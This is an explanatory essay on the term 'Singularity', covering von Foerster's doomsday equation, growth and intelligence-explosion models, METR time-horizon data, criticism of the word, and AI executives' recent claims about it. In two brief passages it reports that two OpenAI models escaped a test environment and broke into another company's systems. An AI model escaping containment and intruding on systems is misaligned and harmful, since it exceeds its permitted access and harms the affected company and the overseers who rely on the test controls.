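For about three decades, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. The follow-ups listed on the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby's website include "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which *Science* printed in 1987. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday.

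By then population growth had already stopped following the formula. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. It dropped below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but earlier growth had put population above the curve, so the failure did not show in the total until the curve caught up in the 1990s, about twenty years later.

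### Why the population curve broke

The formula had to fail before November 2026, whatever people chose to do. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the formula predicted a population doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Human reproduction has a minimum doubling time, which is enough to rule out infinity, as in the example with the months.

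But population left the curve long before it reached that limit. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes this to the model's lack of a term for finite resources, and its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limiting term and gets a reasonable fit. A curve that levels off can fit the data without showing why growth slowed, though. Food didn't run out as many people feared in 1960. Cohen's better explanation is that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

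Von Foerster's paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) describes a letter he found in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read in November 1960 about the predicted doomsday. She was pregnant in middle age and wrote that overpopulation would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted. Fertility has since fallen to near von Foerster's target in much of the world without any central mechanism, and her letter was a better guide to how this would happen than his equation.

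It isn't clear that von Foerster believed the equation. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he didn't really expect the human population to become infinite. The complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, says it was tongue-in-cheek. The paper also playfully runs its formula backwards, which puts the first human, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began by any estimate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says the equation's larger lesson is that past data are a poor guide to a system that can adapt.

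The date got some attention when it arrived. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) recounts in *News just in* that the BBC rang her on 12 November to ask what she thought about the end of the world. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* invited people to Vienna for the 12th and 13th to discuss the sense and nonsense of such predictions. One of its topics was the approaching peak in world population, almost the opposite of the problem von Foerster described.

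The margin of error, plus or minus 5.5 years, measures how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right. It doesn't measure how likely the equation is to stay right. *End of the world in 2026?* found that one could move doomsday to about 2100, change the exponent to 1.17, and still get a reasonably good fit.

### The economists' versions

The economist Michael Kremer offered a model, which Sandberg reviews, to explain why the hyperbola fit population growth for so long. It assumes that people always multiply until they have just enough to live on, so population depends on technology. It also assumes that a larger population contains proportionally more inventors, each building on existing knowledge. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast in percentage terms, and better technology supports more people. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its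 square, which makes e equal to 1, very close to von Foerster's value.

The first assumption stopped being true. As people became richer, they eventually had fewer children, which weakened the loop from technology back to population. That didn't rule out an economic singularity, because output can also grow through investment and ideas. In another model that Sandberg describes, population is fixed and some of the economy's capital goes into research. Suppose the rate of discovery rises with the 0.6th power of existing knowledge and the 0.5th power of capital. Each power is below 1, but they add up to 1.1, and a sum above 1 makes output reach infinity at a finite date.

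David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted hyperbolic growth to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Because his model included random shocks, it gave a range of dates for output to reach infinity, with a median of 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent growth suggests, not as a literal forecast. The output figures for most of that period are rough guesses that depend heavily on population, so he was partly refitting von Foerster's population curve.

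In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus argued that growth could take off if computers and software became good enough substitutes for everything else that goes into production. If that were under way, productivity growth should already be speeding up, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital. He tested for signs like these in the modern economy, and most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that he thought any singularity was probably most of a century away, or more. He wrote before the recent progress in AI, so his tests are now more useful than his estimate of the date.

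Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of singularity that much writing on the subject does not separate. In their "Type I" singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. An economy that grew by 3 per cent this year, 4 per cent next year, 5 per cent the year after and so on forever would be an example. In a "Type II" singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They showed that automating all production of goods could lead to a Type I singularity, and that automating all research might lead to a Type II singularity. But if even one essential task cannot be automated, it can limit growth in the whole economy, however cheap the other tasks become.

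### When AI improves AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI research in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. They expect AI to automate these tasks in that order.

Automation would give each loop an initial boost, but progress might then slow down again. Progress keeps accelerating only if e is above zero, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The next round then starts with more than twice the research effort and finishes sooner.

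For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking effort, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The range extends well to either side of 1, and they think it about 50 per cent likely that the software loop alone would keep accelerating. They give about 75 per cent for software and chip design together and about 90 per cent for all three. These percentages ignore regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so they overstate the overall chance. They are also judgements based on how quickly returns have diminished in the past, and such a pattern can hold for a long time and then stop, as von Foerster's formula did.

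Each loop also has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, new chip designs take many months to reach mass production, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues think these delays may shrink once AI speeds up the work, but it is hard to see how they could fall to zero.

### What do the 2026 figures show?

The most popular curve in this debate comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, with a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024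 and 135 for 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks.

If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold a year, and in three years a 27-hour horizon would reach nearly 14 years of full-time work. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity.

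The falling doubling times suggest growth faster than exponential. If the drop from 135 to 110 days was a steady trend over about four doublings, each doubling took 95 per cent as long as the one before. If that trend continued, the remaining doublings would add up to about six years, and growth would reach infinity in late 2032. If the latest doubling time were a tenth longer, at 121 days, the same method would give about twelve years. But the change could also have been a single step from one steady rate to another, for example if companies found one much better training method and then went on improving steadily. In that case, growth would never reach infinity. A few doublings aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

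The measured time horizons are also uncertain, although the rate at which they double seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the available tasks.

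A deeper problem is that task length may not measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress might look exponential in hours and quite different in units of difficulty. The horizon could even become infinite while the AI's intelligence and computer remained finite. If an AI succeeded on at least half of the tasks of every length, its success rate would not drop below 50 per cent at any length, so it would have no finite horizon.

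METR also looked more directly at feedback in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings properly.

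This is much better evidence for a feedback loop than a chart of time horizons. AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, which Good's argument requires. But the evidence still doesn't show hyperbolic growth. If AI doubles the speed of research once, the doubling time halves once. A mathematical singularity would require each speed-up to lead to another, without the gains running out.

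### How far away are the limits?

Physical limits eventually stop exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth. Sandberg points out that a civilisation spreading through space can't travel faster than light, so the volume it reaches grows at most with the cube of time. Between years 100 and 200 of its expansion, that volume increases eightfold, while an economy that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^30. Knowledge might need less material, but a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. The maximum for a one-kilogram system a metre in radius is around 10^43 bits.

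Limits this remote might not prevent anything people usually mean by the Singularity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply effective computing, the combined power of hardware and algorithms, by about 10^13 before reaching its limits. Better chip technology might add another factor of 10^6, and more factories a factor of 10^5. Each thousandfold increase has recently brought an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so software alone could provide about four more such advances.

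An increase of 10^13 takes about 43 doublings. On the earlier schedule, where the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, growth would reach this limit only a few hours before month 60. The limit keeps growth finite but barely changes the first five years.

Delays matter much more. If each doubling requires a new three-month training run, growth follows the original schedule for only seven doublings, then continues at one doubling every three months. It takes about thirteen years in total to reach the same limit. A training run might yield more than one doubling, though, or AI might find a way to shorten training.

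## Why is the word "Singularity" called misleading?

The word "Singularity" suggests that something will become infinite, which very few people who talk about the Singularity expect. It also has so many meanings that two people can agree a Singularity is coming and expect different things. The other objections need more argument than these two, and the people who stopped using the word did not all have the same reasons.

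### Who stopped using it?

Bostrom had written about the singularity for years, but he dropped the term on the fourth page of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he wrote instead about an intelligence explosion, and particularly about machine superintelligence.

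Bostrom also wanted to distance himself from arguments based on growth curves. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. Bostrom reported these figures but gave them little weight, because he thought there were stronger reasons to expect a revolution in machine intelligence. If he had called his subject "the singularity", many readers would have assumed that his argument was based on the curves.

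Some readers still connected Bostrom's book with the singularity. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) objects that the book's back story comes from "the singularity", whereas technology advances through a complicated exchange between research, development and application.

Yudkowsky also stopped using the word. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*), he called it a "suitcase word" packed with incompatible meanings and details.

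The organisation he had co-founded, the Singularity Institute, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The reasons in the announcement, MIRI (2013), are mostly about branding, not the merits of the word. Singularity University, a separate organisation in California, had acquired the institute's Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. Its market research supported choosing a general name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they pointed out that its activities might change. The institute was already moving towards technical research.

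The researchers' awkwardness suggests that the old name put some people off. But the announcement doesn't call the word confusing or false, and it mentions that staff and supporters had "positive associations" with it.

### One event or a long process?

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei used "the Singularity" for an even more sudden event, in which superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He rejected that idea because cells grow at a fixed speed, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

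Max More tried to keep the word without this meaning. In the 2002 exchange *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he described three kinds of Singularity and said he expected only the third, a surge into a posthuman era. He thought people might be at different stages of it at the same time and would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He expected the surge between 2020 and 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

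The word "Singularity" suggests a single moment. This is only partly because the noun is singular, since "the Industrial Revolution" is too and people don't expect it to have happened on a particular day. Mathematicians also use "singularity" for a point, and futurists have encouraged people to look for one by attaching dates such as 2045. Suppose AI takes over most AI research in 2028 and surpasses the best engineers and lawyers in 2031, and a treatment for ageing finishes its trials in 2045. One could defend any of the three years as the date of the Singularity, and no further fact would decide between them. All three events could happen without a single moment that was unmistakably the Singularity.

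Some forecasts describe something close to a single event. Vinge's "hard takeoff" would last only a few hundred hours, so later historians could reasonably date it. The complaint that the word wrongly suggests a single event is strongest against people who use it before they have argued for a change that fast.

The writer Damien Broderick called the Singularity "the Spike", the title of his 1997 book. This name is no better, since a spike on a graph is at least as sudden as a singularity and usually comes down again.

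### Black holes and walls

*Thought Experiments* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2005), novelist Cory Doctorow's interview with Kurzweil, introduces the Singularity as "the black hole in history". Kurzweil had used the same image in his exchange with More. He wrote that if change ever became infinite, that point would be as impenetrable as a black hole's event horizon, and he immediately mentioned infinite density. This confuses the event horizon with the singularity inside it, which is where the density would be infinite.

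The usual correction, that futurists mean the horizon, is only half right. General relativity lets physicists calculate much of what would happen to a traveller who crossed the horizon, and the calculation fails only at the singularity. So if the claim is that our models will break down, as Vinge wrote, "singularity" is the better comparison. The horizon fits the claim that we can't see what is coming, but that is true of any future event, and what matters is how well we can predict it.

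Another difference is that a traveller can reach a black hole's horizon, whereas More agreed with the Extropian FAQ that the limit of prediction would keep moving. For example, people in 2000 might have been able to foresee thirty years of change, up to 2030. If they could foresee only fifteen years in 2020 and eight in 2030, the limit would move to 2035 and then 2038. They would see less and less far ahead, but they would never reach the limit.

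Vinge also used the image of "an opaque wall across the future", a phrase quoted in Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*. The image implies that nobody can see ahead, but Bostrom had argued in his 1997 message to the Extropians that ignorance belongs to particular people. Kurzweil accepted something similar in his reply to More, as he thought someone would be able to understand the changes happening at any given time, although that someone might be a superintelligence.

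Some unpredictability does come from the world itself. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, in which three objects pull on one another by gravity. Tiny differences in their starting positions usually grow until the forecast is useless, and he thought that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. But this chaos exists whether or not anyone builds a superhuman mind, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to suddenly fail when one appears.

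The mistake matters because it can make careful forecasting seem pointless. As the Los Angeles Review of Books observes of science fiction, if nobody can extrapolate past a tipping point, any vision of what follows is as good as another. Yudkowsky drew a more sensible conclusion in Horgan's interview. He said that not knowing when AI would become capable of strong self-improvement called for a wide range of possible dates, not confidence that the date was far away.

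### "The Rapture for nerds"

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will suddenly take believers up to meet him in the air. MacLeod's joke mocked the futurists, and Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow later adapted the phrase for the title of a novel.

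More, who was part of the movement, had the same worry. He knew a "distressing number" of advocates of longer life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called people who left the future to others "Passive Singularitarians", and thought the danger of passivity was greatest when they imagined the Singularity as inevitable and fixed to a date.

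Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity. On religion, he oddly suggested that people might long for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and that religions had hijacked the idea. He did not explain how ancient people could have come to long for a twenty-first-century technology.

The religious scholar Robert Geraci has made the comparison with religion in most detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced them through the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. In his reading, they believe that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die,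 and that technology will inevitably rescue us by letting us upload our minds into machines and live forever in virtual worlds. They also believe the dead may return as simulations. Geraci noted that Kurzweil had called his own work a "spiritual quest".

Geraci compared this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. Religion affected how people received robots there too, but without a story about escaping the body. This supports his view that the apocalyptic story comes from Western culture and that the technology doesn't require it.

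*The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), by the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, a bestselling evangelical author who wrote in 1970 that the biblical end times could come within about forty years of 1948, when the state of Israel was founded. Both men expected a transformation of the cosmos, in distinct stages, beginning within a generation. Cole-Turner also considered their views profoundly different in important ways. One difference is the role of science. Lindsey wrote that the Rapture would happen "without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets", while Kurzweil relies on science for the whole transformation.

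The comparison fits Kurzweil's merger much better than it fits Good's intelligence explosion. Good's argument doesn't depend on a wish to leave the body, and it includes no promise of a new world. Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes "are not good by default". Still, Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci's work and finds the old techno-utopian dream among Moravec and Kurzweil's "more contemporary emissaries".

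Amodei has tried to avoid this tone. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complained of AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and called it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. Yet giving up the word evidently hasn't rid his own writing of religious echoes, since his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

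None of this shows that the forecasts are false. When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Whether a self-improving AI would keep improving depends on what better algorithms are available, and some people will be escapist whether or not it would.

Yudkowsky's reply follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose you give a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If true and false forecasts are equally likely to attract people who long for salvation, finding such people among the believers doesn't change the odds. If false forecasts are twice as likely to attract them, the odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11 per cent, so finding them is useful evidence against the forecast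 but far from a refutation.

The resemblance matters more to someone who believes in the Singularity only because Kurzweil is confident. If Kurzweil would have been equally confident without good evidence, his confidence is not evidence for it. Arguments don't lose force in this way, because people can check them. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that if the human level were a natural ceiling for AI, investment in chess programs should have brought diminishing returns once they passed the best players, and he said it had not.

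Geraci would have no reason to object, because he wanted people to discuss the religious ideas openly. He said the ideas influence which research gets money and how the public thinks about robots, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

### What has replaced it?

AISafety.info, an introductory site about the risks of advanced AI, reports that people who work on AI alignment no longer use "singularity" much and instead use several terms for different parts of what it covered. One of these, "transformative AI", became common after 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

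| Term | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A cause: AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still | How long this takes and how it affects everyone else |
| Takeoff | The transition to superintelligence, which may be "hard" (quick and sudden) or "soft" (gradual) | What drives it |
| Superintelligence | A level of ability far above the best human minds | When and how anyone reaches it |
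| Transformative AI | An effect on the world at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Whether the AI is more intelligent than people |

Superintelligence and transformative AI can occur separately. A machine that surpassed everyone in every field but only proved theorems in a sealed laboratory would be superintelligent without being transformative, while millions of copies of an AI no cleverer than a competent clerk might transform the economy without being superintelligent. It is hard to describe this difference using only the word "Singularity".

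The new terms are also confusing because, as AISafety.info acknowledges, people have used them with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. "Slow takeoff" is especially confusing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts one, but he expects it to end in hyperbolic growth and considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". It is slow mainly in the sense that it has no sudden jump. "FOOM", a near-synonym of "hard takeoff", is associated with a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Both expect very fast change eventually, but they disagree about whether it will come suddenly from one self-improving system or more gradually from many places.

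"Explosion" and "takeoff" also suggest one dramatic event, so the complaint about dates applies to them too. But people can qualify them with an adjective. Most readers understand "slow takeoff", whereas "slow Singularity" sounds like a contradiction.

Bostrom abandoned the word "Singularity," and his own vocabulary has lasted better. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* takes many of its definitions from *Superintelligence*.

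### Is "the AI exponential" any better?

According to Axios, Amodei prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", although Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all used "Singularity" to describe the present. His phrase describes a process that is already under way, without suggesting infinity or implying that nobody can know what comes next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he argued that governments should regulate AI like cars, aeroplanes and drugs "at the current stage of the exponential", and might later have to treat it more like nuclear material.

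But whether growth is exponential depends on what is being measured. In that essay, he wrote that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power increases. He had described the relationship differently in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a model's results on tasks such as mathematics contests were "log-linear" in the length of its training (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). This means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. A model that scores 40 might score 50 after ten times as much training and 60 after a hundred times as much. If a company increased training tenfold every year, the amount of training would grow exponentially, but the scores would rise in a straight line, by ten points a year.

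Capabilities might still grow exponentially on another scale, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The phrase "the AI exponential" doesn't specify a scale, and it makes choosing one sound unnecessary.

Amodei's clearest example of exponential growth in the interview was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said this couldn't go on forever. At that rate, revenue would reach about $100 trillion in 2029, close to the output of the whole world. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026, but still thought AI would spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology.

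Amodei also told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential", as a warning that AI would soon match the best human experts across most fields, his "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase is strange because an exponential curve has no end and no special point. A listener could easily take it to mean that progress is about to stop, and the word "end" again directs attention to a single approaching date.

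### The case for keeping the word

Many careful writers still use the word. Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic, published a story in *Import AI 458* about what "a positive singularity" might look like (Clark, 2026).

The simplest defence of the word is that a writer can define it and stick to the definition. In 2010, Chalmers said he would use "singularity" only for Good's intelligence explosion. He distinguished this core sense from a looser one, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a stricter one, in which speed or intelligence goes to infinity. Thorstad argues against the idea but is just as clear about what he means by "the singularity hypothesis".

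Transpolitica regrets the confusion over the word "Singularity" and answers it with a strict definition, which requires AIs more intelligent than humans. But the same page is inconsistent, because it begins by describing the Singularity as the anticipated creation of artificial general intelligence, which would include an AI that only equalled humans.

Yudkowsky once defended the word more boldly. In the 1998 debate, Hanson tried to confine the discussion to Vinge's version to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". On this view, the word works like a proper name. People could talk about the Black Death, for example, and disagree about its causes, long before anyone identified the bacterium.

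The people who named the plague, however, had already seen it. A name for something in the future may turn out to refer to nothing, like Vulcan, the planet that nineteenth-century astronomers expected to find inside Mercury's orbit, or to several things that come at different times. Yudkowsky's later remark about the "suitcase word" suggests that he stopped finding his own defence convincing.

Kurzweil has never given up the word. He answered the complaint about infinity by telling More that growth would never literally become infinite, but that it might look infinite to someone who couldn't follow such rapid change. *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), a dialogue he wrote to explain his ideas, begins with non-biological intelligence far surpassing human intelligence. But his Singularity also included the merger of people with their technology, and More's surge included agelessness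 and control over one's own emotions. "Superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" don't cover any of that, and an AI can be transformative while people stay as they are. Writers who think people will change along with their machines still have no other common word for the whole transformation.

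## What do AI leaders mean when they say the Singularity has begun?

Some leaders of AI companies also still use the word, and since 2025 they have applied it to the present. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog essay, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

He may have been thinking of the horizon as a point of no return that people can cross without noticing, since he wrote in his next sentence that the approach of superintelligence had so far been much less weird than one would expect. He can't have meant that nobody could see what was coming, because he went on to describe it. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

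His evidence was a feedback loop in which researchers used AI tools to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. He saw other loops in AI revenue paying for more data centres and in robots that might one day build robots. So the essay combines accelerating change with the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The essay is correct if AI tools now help people build better AI tools sooner.

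Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. If any such help counts as larval self-improvement, the takeoff began long before OpenAI existed. Altman also wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Like the knee of Kurzweil's curve, that description could fit any date, so it gives no reason to think people passed a horizon in 2025 in particular.

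Readers made Altman's claim stronger or objected to its tone. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, whereas Altman had described only a larval form of self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine". The word "gentle" does make it easy to confuse how the change feels with how it ends. Altman argued that the change would feel manageable to people living through it, but it could feel that way for years and still end badly.

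### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, xAI, has been saying since January 2026 that the Singularity is here, according to Axios. In late July he wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but it doesn't support the second, because being superhuman at many things falls short of superintelligence.

By November Musk was claiming something closer to that. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces a news item about two of his messages from 22 November. In one he says that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". In the other he welcomes readers to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in a new version of FSD, Tesla's driving software. A car that crashed a twenty-fifth as often would save many lives, but it would be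 an advance only in driving, not a Singularity in any of the usual senses.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, has been more cautious. He has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that we are approaching it gradually and haven't reached it yet. The remark depends on a forecast, and would turn out to be wrong if AI stopped improving in 2028. Hassabis didn't say what the Singularity would be. In August 2026 he was giving up the daily running of DeepMind to concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence, so he probably had that in mind, or something beyond it.

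### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

Journalists disagreed about what Altman had claimed. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) explained it as the point at which AI surpasses humans. Either could happen without the other. A system less capable than people might steadily improve its own design, and a system that surpassed people might have no part in designing its successor.

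Altman explained that he and his colleagues were now in "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they had talked about superintelligent AI, which favours the second reading, but Altman didn't say that OpenAI had built a superintelligence. His claim is easiest to defend if "singularity" means what it did in his 2025 essay, where he wrote that it "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine. The word then refers to a period, and AI's recent record is enough to make the claim true. But almost nothing could make it false, since, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

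### "On the eve of the singularity"

In December Altman seemed to move the date later. On an Andreessen Horowitz podcast released on the 6th, he said he thought "the SF crowd" (San Francisco's AI enthusiasts) was right that we are "on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026) quotes the sentence in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* and defines the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. Sanders (2026) adds in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

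Altman mentioned two developments that could come after the eve. One was the next generation of models, which he expected to invent things that nobody could have invented before, such as new chips and perhaps nanobots or space elevators. The other was full recursive self-improvement, which hasn't started yet. He said he was not very confident that people could "push the button" on it without anything going wrong for them. If he meant the second, the Singularity is an intelligence explosion, and the December statement will be true if one starts soon. Altman didn't say how soon. He said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, but he didn't offer that year as a deadline.

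If "singularity" means the same thing in July and December, the two statements contradict each other. A change of mind probably doesn't explain this, because Altman put himself both inside the Singularity and just before it in a single December podcast of about 46 minutes. In an edited translation of the podcast, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he says the oddest thing about living through the singularity so far was how strange time had come to feel.

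More likely, Altman uses "Singularity" for both a period and an event he expects during it. People use "election" the same way. In early November, a candidate may say she is in the middle of an election, meaning the campaign, and also that she is on the eve of the election, meaning the vote. Both statements are correct, but listeners have to work out which meaning she intends. Altman did little to clarify which he meant.

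His December position is harder to reconcile with the 2025 essay. He now wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast and how far self-improvement may go, which he said was a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Such limits would be of little use if people had already passed a point of no return. Either he no longer thinks they have, or he meant "event horizon" only as a vivid way of saying that AI was improving quickly.

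Altman also proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This is an unusual version of the event horizon thesis. Vinge thought the future would become unpredictable once greater minds existed, whereas Altman assumed that predictability depends on the size of the gap in intelligence, and that people can choose the gap. He didn't want the limit to last forever, because he expected people to become more intelligent, either through biology and neural interfaces or because machines would explain things better. Hanson had made much the same point about explanations in 1998.

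### What do the critics think the word means?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave the fullest reply to the July statement in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They answer no, and say that the term has "a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge's 1993 essay. In their version, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself, and progress then becomes too fast for people to predict or control. This combines arrival, an intelligence explosion and the event horizon thesis. Vinge discussed all three, but only superhumanity was essential to his idea, and it didn't have to come from machines alone. Requiring all three also makes it easier to answer no, because one unmet condition is enough.

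Their main argument is that current models cannot make themselves smarter. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights stay the same while people use it. The models that broke into another company's systems learned nothing from doing so. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

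This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a chatbot gets smarter as it talks. It is less effective against Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine, because the designer doesn't have to change. If a model with fixed weights planned and ran the entire next training run, and the resulting model did the same, there would be an intelligence explosion without any model altering itself. The important part of Riemer and Peter's argument is that people still start each training run.

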